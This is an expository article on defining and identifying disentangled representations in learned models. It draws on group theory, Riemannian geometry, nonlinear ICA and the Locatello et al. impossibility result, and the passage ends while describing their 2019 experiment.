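# Factoring learned representations with group actions and Riemannian geometry

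## Background on factors, manifolds and groups

A learned representation is the vector of numbers that a trained model assigns to an input, such as an image. Researchers call the representation disentangled when it splits into parts that each change with only one aspect of the input. They have defined the term in many ways, and one line of work defines it precisely using group theory, the study of transformations and how they combine, and Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces with well-defined lengths and angles.

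A factor is one aspect of the data that can vary while the others stay fixed. In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) rendered 100,000 images of the Stanford Bunny, a widely used 3D scan of a rabbit figurine. They chose the rabbit's orientation and the lamp's position on a sphere at random and kept everything else fixed, so the factors of this dataset are pose and lighting. A factor may need several numbers to describe it. Pose takes three, two for the direction of an axis and one for the angle turned about it, and lighting takes two, such as the lamp's latitude and longitude on the sphere.

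Suppose a model turns each image into a vector of ten numbers. The representation is disentangled if, for instance, six of the numbers respond only to the rabbit's rotation and the other four only to the lamp. The parts can also be two complementary subspaces that don't line up with individual coordinates. A common type of model, the β-VAE, failed this test in 2020, when Pfau and colleagues trained 130 of them on the bunny images. A β-VAE compresses each image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it, with a penalty that people expected to encourage disentangled coordinates. In the best-scoring model, every coordinate changed both the pose and the lighting.

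Splitting a representation into parts is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A program that needs only the pose can ignore the lighting part, and someone who wants the same rabbit under a different lamp can change only the lighting part and decode the result. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) add in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* that new combinations of familiar values may help a system generalise. It is less clear how far these benefits have appeared in practice. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* that models built on independent hidden variables have not consistently produced representations that help with later tasks. Self-supervised encoders, which are trained on prediction tasks made from the data itself, often learn features that look disentangled without being designed to, but there is still no general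 theory of why those features should be read as separate factors.

### Manifolds and metrics

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, although as a whole it may bend or close up on itself. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, and the set of bunny images is a five-dimensional one. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions (more with colour). But five numbers determine the pose and the lamp, so the images form only a five-dimensional sheet in that space. This assumes that different settings give different images. A featureless white ball would look the same in every pose, so its images would form a two-dimensional sheet.

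The tangent space at a point contains all the velocities with which one can leave the point while staying on the manifold. For the surface of a ball, it is the plane that touches the surface at that point. For an image of a bunny, it has five dimensions, three for turning the bunny and two for moving the lamp. Splitting the manifold into factors therefore splits every tangent space too, and some methods look for the split in the tangent spaces.

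A metric is an inner product on each tangent space that varies smoothly from point to point. In coordinates, it is a positive definite matrix G, where the inner product of tangent vectors v and w is vᵀGw and the length of v is √(vᵀGv). On a plane with Cartesian coordinates, G is the identity matrix everywhere. On a sphere of radius 1 with latitude φ and longitude λ, G is diagonal with entries 1 (for steps north) and cos²φ (for steps east), so a degree of longitude at latitude 60° is half as long as at the equator. The same smooth manifold can have different metrics, as the surfaces of an egg and a ball do, so someone has to choose the metric for a learned representation.

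A metric also determines geodesics, the straightest paths, such as lines on the plane and great circles on the sphere. Short enough pieces of them are shortest paths. Curvature measures how far the geometry departs from that of the plane. For example, a triangle on the globe with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270° instead of 180°. An arrow carried around this triangle without turning relative to the surface comes back rotated by 90°, an effect called holonomy. On the plane, the arrow comes back unrotated. The same is true on a cylinder, which is flat even though it bends in the surrounding space, because a sheet of paper can be rolled into one without stretching.

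### Groups, actions and orbits

Informally, a group is a collection of transformations, including the one that changes nothing, that can be composed and undone. Higgins and colleagues use a grid world with a single object, which can step up, down, left or right, or step around a circle of hues. When the object leaves the grid, it reappears on the opposite side. With N columns, N rows and N hues, there are N³ states. The horizontal moves, the vertical moves and the colour changes each form a group of N elements. Each element of the direct product of these three groups is a triple, such as "two steps right, one step up, four hues on", and triples compose entry by entry. Moves from different entries commute, so stepping right and then changing colour has the same result as doing them in the reverse order.

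Rotations about the x, y and z axes do not combine into a direct product, because their order matters. A die turned 90° about one axis and then 90° about another ends up in a different orientation if the order is reversed. Higgins and colleagues conclude that a representation should hold 3D pose in one subspace, rather than use a separate subspace for each axis. Pose as a whole can still be separate from colour or lighting.

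An action is a rule for how each transformation in a group moves the points of a space, where composing transformations corresponds to composing their moves. The same group can act on many spaces. For example, rotations can act on rabbits and on the positions of a lamp. The orbit of a point is the set of all points the group can move it to. The orbit of one lamp position under all rotations is a sphere.

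When a group is smooth, as the rotation groups are, and acts smoothly, every orbit is a manifold. The bunny images are the orbit of one image under a product of two rotation groups, one of which turns the rabbit while the other moves the lamp around the rabbit's centre. The product group has six dimensions, but the orbit has only five because rotating the lamp about the line joining it to the centre leaves it in place. The orbit is the product of two manifolds, the set of all orientations of the rabbit and a sphere of lamp positions.

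A product of groups does not always produce a product of manifolds, though. Suppose the rabbit sits on a turntable against a blank background, and a camera with its own lamp attached circles the same axis. Turning the table and moving the camera are separate, commuting transformations, each with a full circle of settings. But the image depends only on the angle between the rabbit and the camera, so the images form a single circle rather than a product of two circles.

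Commuting also has a geometric meaning at small scales, which Pfau and colleagues explain with analogies. In a flat space, the analogy "a is to b as c is to d" is completed by a parallelogram, d = b + c − a. If the step from a to b turns the rabbit and the step from a to c moves the lamp, then d is the image with both changes, in either order. If both steps rotate the rabbit, but about different axes, the two orders give different candidates for d, with no reason to prefer either. The parallelogram closes for directions in different factors but may not for directions within one curved factor. Pfau and colleagues propose using these failures as evidence of where the factors lie.

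That proposal requires a product metric, not just a product of manifolds. In a product metric, the squared length of a step is the squared length of its pose part plus the squared length of its lighting part, and each term depends only on its own factor. A sphere without its poles is a product manifold, an interval of latitudes times a circle of longitudes, but its usual metric is not a product metric because the length of a given change in longitude depends on the latitude. Pixel distance between the bunny images has the same problem. A small turn of the bunny changes many pixels when the lamp is to the side, but may change hardly any when the lamp is behind it and the near side is dark.

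Some theories do not require a product metric. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) treats the factors as parts of a product manifold and derives its results from conditions on how each factor changes the observations, for instance that no two factors affect the same pixel. Such conditions can also fail, as when a lamp and a rabbit's pose affect the same pixels.

### Identifiability and the meaning of "up to"

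Even when the factors exist, the data may not be enough to find them. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain this with coins in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, enough tosses reveal θ, so the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive. The frequency of heads then depends only on μ/σ, so no algorithm can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2, however many tosses it has.

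Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic case in which the hidden quantities can be recovered. The model is x = As, where s is a vector of n statistically independent sources, such as the voices of n people in a room, and A is an unknown invertible n × n matrix. The observer sees only the mixtures x, such as the recordings of n microphones, and must find s and A from them.

ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. If they have unit variance, their joint density is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the sources therefore leaves their density unchanged, and rotating A the other way to compensate leaves the distribution of x unchanged too, so the rotation cannot be detected. Two independent sources distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Tilting the square makes its coordinates dependent, because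 near a corner a large value of one forces the other towards the middle, so requiring independence rules the rotation out. A single Gaussian source among the others does no harm, because an undetectable rotation needs two Gaussian sources. In general, ICA recovers the sources if at most one of them is Gaussian, a result that goes back to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and that Comon made well known in 1994.

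The method recovers the sources up to order and scale. The data don't determine the order of the voices, and doubling a source while halving the matching column of A leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both. "Up to" introduces the changes that the data cannot detect and that the user has agreed to ignore.

The strength of an identifiability result depends on what follows "up to". When a factor has several dimensions, as pose does, Matthes and colleagues aim for recovery up to the order of the factors and an arbitrary invertible remapping within each one. A model may then encode pose in any coordinates, as long as they don't depend on lighting. Recovery up to an arbitrary linear map of the whole vector would be a much weaker result, since such a map can mix pose with lighting. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) separates linear equivalence from permutation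 equivalence for this reason, and uses the word "disentangled" only for the latter. A deep network also has to undo a nonlinear mixing, and for general nonlinear mixing the independence of the sources is no longer enough to identify them. Matthes and colleagues point out that without identifiability, two training runs on the same data may encode incompatible factors.

### Two senses of "disentangled"

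The statistical sense of "disentangling" comes from independent component analysis (ICA). In Cunningham's version, an encoder disentangles the data if the probability density of its output factors into one term per coordinate, p(s) = p₁(s₁) × … × p_d(s_d). In the symmetry-based sense, from Higgins and colleagues, the group of transformations is a direct product, and each part of the representation changes under one of the component groups and stays fixed under the others. Pfau and colleagues describe the contrast as one between a product of distributions and a product of groups.

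A representation can pass either test and fail the other. If photographers nearly always place the lamp in front of the rabbit's face, pose and lighting are strongly correlated in the photographs, and a representation with one part for each fails the statistical test. It may still pass the symmetry-based test, because one can turn the rabbit without moving the lamp. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, observe that factors are rarely independent in real data and propose an information-theoretic definition that allows for dependence. A representation can also pass the statistical test and fail the symmetry-based one. If an object's position and hue are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, rotating the two axes by 45° gives new coordinates that are also independent, but moving the object now changes both coordinates.

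Nobody has settled how the senses of disentanglement fit together. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) states that its algebraic, symmetry-based formulation is not yet compatible with some of the statistical definitions. In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) look for a common core of the definitions in abstract notions of a product, and find crucial differences as well as similarities. Matthes and colleagues define factors by their effect on the observations, which may or may not agree with either sense. Cunningham writes in 2026 that there is still no universal notion. A claim that a representation is disentangled therefore means little unless we know which sense its author means.

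The first step in factoring a representation is to state the factors, which in the symmetry-based sense means naming the transformations and how the group splits. The next is to check that the available data can determine the split, because an algorithm will return an answer even if the problem is unidentifiable. If observations alone are not enough, the missing information can come from transitions (records of an observation, the transformation applied to it and the resulting observation) or from a metric, perhaps with statistical independence as well. The final step is to score the result in a way that matches the sense of disentanglement being claimed. Language models are a harder case because text, unlike objects such as a rabbit and a lamp, has no agreed list of transformations.

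## Stating the factors as a group action

The definition of Higgins and colleagues starts from a set W of world states. In their grid world, a state consists of a column, a row and a hue. A map b turns each state into an observation in a set O, such as a picture, and a model h turns each observation into a vector in a space Z. The definition concerns the composite map f = h ∘ b, which takes each state to its vector. A group G acts on the states and is a direct product G = G₁ × … × Gₙ, with one subgroup per factor.

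The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition of G if:

1. G also acts on Z.
2. The map f is equivariant, which means that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g and every state w.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that each subgroup Gᵢ acts on Zᵢ and leaves the other parts fixed. With two factors, (g₁, g₂)·(z₁, z₂) = (g₁·z₁, g₂·z₂).

Equivariance means that moving the object and then encoding the picture gives the same vector as encoding the picture and then applying the matching move to the vector. This alone is easy to achieve. If f sends different states to different vectors, we can define the action on Z by going back to the state, transforming it and encoding it again: g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)). This works even for a lookup table that assigns a random vector to each of the N³ states. The split rules out the lookup table because it requires one part of the vector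 to depend only on the column, another only on the row and another only on the hue.

The transformations have to form a group, so it must be possible to undo each of them. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) gives the example of eating a collectible item, which may not qualify. Steps on a grid with walls don't qualify either. If a step right leaves an object in the last column where it is, an object in that column after the step may have started there or in the column before, so the step can't be undone. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) extends both equivariance and the split to actions that do not form a group.

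### Why the map must be injective

A representation can satisfy the definition without containing any information. If f sends every state to the zero vector, it is equivariant because every linear action keeps zero at zero, and the split holds for any decomposition of G. A grid-world model can also satisfy the definition if it encodes the column and the row but always puts zero in the part for hue.

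Higgins and colleagues agree with the common view that a disentangled representation should capture all the factors, but their three conditions don't guarantee this. They discuss maps that send two states to the same vector, for instance because one object hides another, and suggest that a viewer who can move around will be able to tell the states apart. To exclude the constant map, one has to add the condition that f is injective, so that different states get different vectors.

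Because f is a composite, both of its steps must preserve the differences between states. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, make the condition on the model explicit by assuming that a decoder can recover every image from its vector. The condition on the observations matters for Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, who drop the world states and let G act on the data directly. They describe this formulation as equivalent to the original under mild conditions. An injective b ensures that each transformation has a well-defined effect on the image, which would fail if two states looked the same but a transformation made them look different.

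Sometimes only a constant representation can be disentangled. Suppose a camera circles a rabbit on a turntable, and the image depends only on the difference θ − φ between the table's angle and the camera's. The part of the vector for the table must not change when the camera moves. But this part is a function of θ − φ, and moving the camera takes θ − φ through all its values, so the part must be constant. The same argument applies to the part for the camera.

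### The grid world in coordinates

For the grid world, Higgins and colleagues give a map that does satisfy the definition and is injective. It uses three complex numbers of modulus one:

f(x, y, c) = (exp(2πix/N), exp(2πiy/N), exp(2πic/N))

Moving the object one step right multiplies the first number by exp(2πi/N) and leaves the other two unchanged. After N steps, the number has gone once around the circle and, like the object, is back where it started.

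In real coordinates, each complex number becomes a pair, and multiplying by exp(iθ) becomes the 2×2 rotation matrix R(θ) with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The transformation "a steps right, b steps up, k hues on" then acts on six real numbers through a matrix with three rotation blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

diag(R(2πa/N), R(2πb/N), R(2πk/N))

With N = 4, for example, a step right is a quarter turn, and the four columns have the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

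Three numbers can describe the state, but if the actions are matrices, the representation needs six once N is greater than 2. An invertible linear map on a single real number multiplies it by some constant λ. Since N steps bring the object back, λᴺ must equal 1, so λ is 1 or −1, and a single number can distinguish at most two columns. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a cyclic world with two coordinates and no colour, where a linear action needs four dimensions rather than two.

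Higgins and colleagues also trained CCI-VAE, a variant of the β-VAE, on pictures of the grid world, with shades of grey for the hues. Its code was roughly f(x, y, c) ≈ (λ₁x, λ₂y, λ₃c) for some constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Each factor has its own coordinate, as one would hope, but the code loses the cyclic structure. The columns lie along a line rather than a circle, so the first and last columns, which are neighbours in the grid, are as far apart as possible in the code. A step right adds λ₁ to the first coordinate, except at the edge, where it subtracts (N − 1)λ₁.

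This code still counts as disentangled if the action on Z includes the jump at the edge. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a second network to predict the effect of each move on a code of this kind, and it learned the jump approximately. But the action isn't linear, because even away from the edge a step adds a constant, and a linear map can't move the origin. Adding dimensions didn't help by itself. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave CCI-VAE four dimensions for the two coordinates, it used only two. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, likewise found that standard VAEs do not generally learn a linear disentangled representation, and that learning one requires changing the training objective.

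### The linear version

A disentangled representation is linear if every transformation in its group action is an invertible matrix. Higgins and colleagues expect linearity to make the effects of transformations easier to learn. In a basis that follows the split into subspaces Zᵢ, the matrices are block-diagonal, and the block for each Zᵢ depends only on the element of Gᵢ.

Not every injective map with a linear action qualifies. Consider a grid without colour where N is odd, and the map

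f(x, y) = (exp(2πi(x + y)/N), exp(2πi(x − y)/N))

Every move multiplies the two numbers by constants, so the action is linear. The map is also injective, because x + y and x − y determine 2x and 2y, which determine x and y when N is odd. But a step right or a step up changes both numbers.

The first number is the product of exp(2πix/N), which only horizontal moves change, and exp(2πiy/N), which only vertical moves change. This is a simple example of a tensor product. If G₁ acts linearly on m numbers v₁, …, vₘ and G₂ on n numbers w₁, …, wₙ, then G₁ × G₂ acts linearly on the mn products vᵢwⱼ. For groups such as the ones here, a linear action on a complex vector space splits into blocks that contain no smaller invariant subspace. When the group is a direct product G₁ × G₂, each block is a tensor product of a block for G₁ and a block for G₂.

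If G₂ acts trivially on its side of the product, only G₁ changes the block, so the block can go into Z₁. If both subgroups act non-trivially, both change the block, so it can't go into either part, and it can't be split because it has no smaller invariant subspace. The linear definition therefore excludes such blocks. The turntable images have this problem because their natural code, exp(i(θ − φ)), is the product of exp(iθ) and exp(−iφ).

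Products of this kind are common in raw pixels. When the lamp lights a matte patch on the rabbit, the patch's brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between its normal and the direction of the lamp. This cosine is a sum of three products, each multiplying a number that depends on the pose by one that depends on the lamp. A model that disentangles pose from lighting has to undo these products, which is one reason it usually can't be linear in the pixels, even when the group acts linearly on its output.

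### Rotations in three dimensions

The order of two rotations can affect the result. Suppose the rabbit's ears point up, along the z-axis. A 90° turn about the x-axis takes (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y), so the ears now point along (0, −1, 0). A 90° turn about the y-axis then leaves them there, because they lie on that axis. If the turn about the y-axis comes first, it takes (x, y, z) to (z, y, −x), so the ears point along (1, 0, 0), and the turn about the x-axis leaves them there.

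Suppose a representation had separate parts for rotation about x, y and z. The turn about x would change only the first part and the turn about y only the second, so the final vector would be the same in either order. But the two final orientations differ, and an injective f must give them different vectors, so no such representation exists.

As Higgins and colleagues point out, the three sets of rotations resemble the factors of a direct product. Any two share only the identity, and together they generate every rotation. They aren't factors themselves only because rotations from different sets don't generally commute. Choosing other subgroups doesn't help, because the group of 3D rotations isn't a direct product of smaller groups.

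The action on pose as a whole can be linear. The directions of the rabbit's ears and nose, three numbers each, determine its orientation, and a rotation acts on both by the same 3×3 matrix. Adding three numbers for the lamp's direction gives a linear disentangled representation of pose and lighting in nine dimensions.

### What the definition leaves open

A representation is disentangled only with respect to a chosen decomposition of the group. For example, a model might encode position in one part of its representation and hue in another, with every horizontal or vertical move changing both coordinates of the position part. This representation is disentangled with respect to position and hue, but entangled with respect to column, row and hue. Higgins and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because different tasks may need different levels of detail.

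The group may also split into more factors than intended. With six hues, each hue's number is determined by its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. A step of three hues changes only the remainder modulo 2, and a step of four changes only the remainder modulo 3, so the group of hue shifts is a direct product of two smaller cyclic groups. Higgins and colleagues suggest that the same can happen whenever the number of hues, N, isn't prime, and give N = 4 as an example, but this is a mistake. In a product of two groups of order 2, applying any transformation twice has no effect, whereas moving one step twice around a circle of four hues leads to the opposite hue. A cyclic group splits only if N has at least two different prime factors.

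More worryingly, a decomposition can mix the factors. The map in x + y and x − y above is entangled with respect to horizontal and vertical moves. But for odd N, the diagonal moves "one right, one up" and "one right, one down" also generate two cyclic groups whose direct product is the whole group of moves. The map is disentangled with respect to these groups, because each diagonal move changes only one of x + y and x − y. The abstract group does not favour either decomposition. Mixing may be harmless for diagonals, but the same construction applied to column and hue produces factors such as "one step right and one hue forward".

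Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world makes some decompositions natural, and leave the problem of finding them to future work. They suggest that an agent could find them by acting and observing what stays the same. For instance, gravity makes vertical movement different from horizontal movement. In practice, the person who states the factors also chooses the decomposition, and a claim of disentanglement should include that choice.

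The definition also doesn't fix the basis inside each part. Any invertible linear change of coordinates within Zᵢ gives another linear disentangled representation, and if linearity isn't required, any invertible remapping within Zᵢ gives another disentangled representation. Even in the linear case, the speed of rotation may not be fixed. With N = 5, a step right could turn the first complex number by 144° instead of 72°. The five columns would still get five different codes, but neighbouring columns would no longer be neighbours on the circle. The definition also allows a factor to have more than one coordinate, which researchers had disagreed about.

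### Commuting directions on a manifold

In the symmetry-based definition, the factors' actions commute because the group is a direct product. Qiu (2022), in *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective*, obtains commutativity without starting from a group. Qiu assumes the data lie on a smooth manifold and calls a function disentangling if its inputs are locally the coordinates of a chart, a map that labels each point in a patch of the manifold with a list of numbers.

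Qiu defines a factor as a smooth flow θ(t, p), which gives the data point reached from p by varying the factor by t. Varying by s and then by t must have the same effect as varying by s + t, and a factor that applies to a point must change it. The flow only has to exist locally, which allows for factors such as tail length that only some mammals have.

The main theorem concerns a set of factors whose directions of change are linearly independent at every point. These factors are the coordinates of some local chart if and only if they commute:

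θᵢ(s, θⱼ(t, p)) = θⱼ(t, θᵢ(s, p))

If each factor has its own coordinate in a chart, varying a factor adds to that coordinate, so the order in which two factors are varied doesn't matter. The converse is less obvious but also holds on manifolds. If the directions are independent and the variations commute, the factors split locally into separate coordinates.

Qiu illustrates the theorem with portraits that one can shift across the image or rotate about its centre. These factors are not separable, even though we can generate all the images from one portrait by choosing a shift and an angle. If we shift first and then rotate by 45°, changing the horizontal shift moves the person along a tilted line. If we rotate first and then shift, changing the angle turns the person about a point that has moved with them, rather than about the centre of the image. In both cases the shift and angle are valid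 coordinates, but at least one of them no longer corresponds to the original transformation. Similarly, yaw, pitch and roll are local coordinates for an aircraft's orientation, but changing the pitch turns the aircraft about an axis that depends on its yaw.

Requiring factors to commute helps rule out impossible sets of factors, but it doesn't select among the possible ones. On a plane, horizontal and vertical movement commute, and so do rotation about the origin and movement away from it, except at the origin itself. Qiu leaves the choice between such coordinate systems to the observer. His factors are also one-dimensional flows. Higgins and colleagues treat 3D pose as a single factor, but under Qiu's definition it would consist of several flows that don't commute with one another.

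### The topological objection

A disentangled representation may exist as a map between sets even when a neural network can't compute it, because networks usually compute continuous functions. Bouchacourt and colleagues argue that this happens for very simple transformations. Their smallest example is the space of all three-pixel images, ℝ³, under cyclic shifts. They want one part of the code to contain all the information about the shift and nothing else, and another to contain everything else and stay fixed under shifts.

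The image [1, 0, 0] has three shifted versions, which must have different codes in the part of the representation for shifts. Since this part must not depend on which image was shifted, the versions of every other image must use the same three codes. But the black image [0, 0, 0] has only one version, and a function can't map it to three codes.

Their theorem extends this to any finite group acting on ℝᴺ, for continuous, invertible encoders. As before, the part for the group takes only as many values as the group has elements, and these values are isolated points. The images form a connected space, and a continuous map can't send a connected space onto several isolated points.

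The same problem occurs near every image with a symmetry, not just black images. For example, rotating an equilateral triangle by 120° gives the same picture. If one corner has a tiny dent, the rotated picture is almost identical to the original, but the code for pose must take a clearly different value.

How much this counts against the definition of Higgins and colleagues depends on the requirement that the part for the group contain *nothing else*, which is stronger than anything in their three conditions. For the three-pixel images, write ω = exp(2πi/3) and take

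f(p₀, p₁, p₂) = (p₀ + p₁ω + p₂ω², p₀ + p₁ + p₂)

This map is linear, continuous and injective. A shift multiplies the first number by ω and leaves the second unchanged. This holds for the black image too, because its first number is zero. But the size of the first number varies between images, so it gives some information about which image it came from. The definition by Higgins and colleagues allows this, because it only requires that the other *subgroups* leave a part fixed, and here no subgroup changes one image into an essentially different one.

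Making shape a factor with its own group can't close this gap if some shapes are symmetric and others aren't. In a direct product, every change of shape commutes with rotation. So if a rotation leaves the original shape unchanged, it also leaves the new shape unchanged, and no such change can turn a symmetric shape into an asymmetric one.

I think the theorem is a serious problem for the more ambitious goal of combining one object's pose code with any other object's shape code.

 

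Experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues suggest that this goal is hard in practice too. They trained a VAE, a β-VAE and CCI-VAE on rotated handwritten digits. With only the digit 4, one coordinate of each model roughly tracked the rotation. With all ten digits, rotation affected many coordinates, and its effect wasn't confined to a low-dimensional subspace. They then gave an autoencoder the angle between pairs of images and made it use a single 2×2 rotation block. This worked for some digits, but on 2,000 simple shapes the autoencoder often replaced the shape with a different, stereotyped one. The models were small, and Bouchacourt and colleagues don't rule out that larger ones with more data would do better.

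To fix this, they let each transformation act on the whole vector. Under their definition, a model is disentangled if it is equivariant and has a separate operator for each subgroup, even if every operator changes every coordinate. The subgroups needn't commute, so the definition covers combinations such as rotating and shifting an image.

For a cyclic group of order K, they propose a shift operator. For the k-th transformation, it divides the vector into sets of K entries and cyclically shifts the entries in each set by k places. This operator suits a linear encoder because its trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, matches that of an image shift. Two linear actions of a finite group are the same up to a change of basis exactly when their traces agree for every transformation. An image shift leaves no pixel in place, so its trace is zero, as is the shift operator's. A matrix with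 a single rotation block and ones on the rest of the diagonal has trace N − 2 + 2 cos θ, which is positive when the number of pixels, N, is greater than four, so no invertible linear encoder can turn image shifts into a single rotation block. With the shift operator, a linear autoencoder learned to rotate the simple shapes.

For shifts in two directions, Bouchacourt and colleagues show that the right operator on the whole vector is a tensor product of the horizontal and vertical operators. This product contains the blocks that the linear definition of Higgins and colleagues excludes. The new definition keeps the information in those blocks but no longer splits the vector into parts. An encoder that copies the pixels satisfies it, as long as someone supplies the operators that shift and rotate images. Such a model lets a user change one factor at a time, but a program that needs only the pose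 can't read it from one part of the vector.

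## Checking whether observations alone can determine the factors

Pfau and colleagues knew the pose and lighting in every bunny image because they had rendered the images. Most datasets contain only the observations, so even a precise definition of the factors may not be enough to find them, because a different set of factors may explain the same data equally well. Linear ICA rules out the alternatives by requiring the factors to be independent, but this requirement is not enough when the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

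### Independent components are easy to make

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, because one can construct independent components from almost any data, whether or not those components are meaningful.

For example, height and weight are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. No information is lost, because height and percentile together determine weight. We could instead keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. The two variables in each pair are independent, and nothing in the data gives us a reason to prefer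 one pair over the other.

With more variables, the construction continues one variable at a time, replacing each new variable with its percentile given all the earlier ones. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that any observed variable can then be one of the independent components, which is absurd. In the example of voices and microphones, the raw recording from any one microphone would count as one of the voices.

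A journal version of the result followed in 1999. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen summarises it as showing that the solution is highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure. The paper also proposes an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity.

### The rotation counterexample

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give a construction that mixes every factor with every other. It is easiest to follow with two factors. Suppose an object's position z₁ and hue z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a square. Simply tilting the square would make its coordinates dependent. But we can first stretch the square into a distribution that looks the same from every angle, then rotate it, and finally squeeze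 it back into a square:

1. Replace each factor with aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(zᵢ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. Then a₁ and a₂ are independent standard Gaussians.
2. Rotate by 45°, so that a′₁ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and a′₂ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2. These are also independent standard Gaussians, since a rotation doesn't affect their joint density.
3. Set z′ᵢ = Φ(a′ᵢ). Then z′₁ and z′₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, exactly like position and hue.

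Four examples show the effect:

| Position, hue (z₁, z₂) | Gaussian values (a₁, a₂) | After rotation (a′₁, a′₂) | New factors (z′₁, z′₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.50, 0.92 |

Moving the object from 0.50 to 0.84 without changing its hue raises both new factors to 0.76. Changing only the hue lowers the first new factor and raises the second. If both the position and the hue change, the first new factor returns to its starting value.

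Let the whole construction be denoted by m, so that z′ = m(z), and let b be the map from states to images. One model draws a position and a hue, which together form z, and produces the image b(z). A second model draws z′ from the same uniform distribution and produces the image b(m⁻¹(z′)). Both models produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no algorithm that receives only images can determine which model produced them. An output that separates position from hue is disentangled with respect to the first model but entangled with respect to the second.

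The construction works for any independent factors with a density, because one can first convert each factor to its percentile and convert it back at the end. It also works for any angle that isn't a multiple of 90°, so there are infinitely many alternatives. With more than two factors, one needs an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues use I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector with no entry equal to 0 or ±1/√2.

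For a standard VAE, a rotation is enough, without the stretching and squeezing, because the model already assumes Gaussian factors. As Khemakhem and colleagues note, the first operation in the decoder can absorb this rotation, so the wrong model is no more complicated than the right one.

### What the theorem rules out

Locatello and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a vector z has a density and at least two factors, all independent, then infinitely many invertible maps m leave its distribution unchanged but make every coordinate of m(z) change with every coordinate of z, almost everywhere.

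Therefore, no method can find the factors from observations alone for *every* model with independent factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this result holds even with infinite data, where some simple supervised methods are guaranteed to converge to the right answer.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the map b, so a method may still succeed on a particular dataset. Suppose we know that b is linear. If position and hue are uniform, the stretching and squeezing in m makes the second model's map b(m⁻¹(z′)) nonlinear, so we can reject it. If the factors are Gaussian, m is just a rotation and the second map is linear too, so we can't reject it. Linear ICA has the same exception. Some restrictions on nonlinear maps also make independent factors identifiable.

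Locatello and colleagues call such assumptions inductive biases and argue that a method needs them in both the model and the data. The model has to favour some solutions over others, and the favoured solutions have to be the true ones for that data. A β-VAE may happen to favour the right rotation on one dataset and the wrong one on another.

Theorem 1 covers only independent factors, but Khemakhem and colleagues show that the problem remains when factors are correlated. Rotating correlated factors directly would disturb their correlations, so we first use the percentile construction to turn them into independent Gaussians, which works for any joint distribution. We can then rotate the Gaussians and undo the construction, which gives mixed factors with exactly the original distribution, including its correlations. So knowing how pose and lighting are correlated isn't enough to separate them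 if the map can be anything.

### The experiment of 2019

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time succeeded anyway. They compared six variants of the VAE, including the β-VAE, each with a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. Using the same architecture throughout, they trained every method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

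On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

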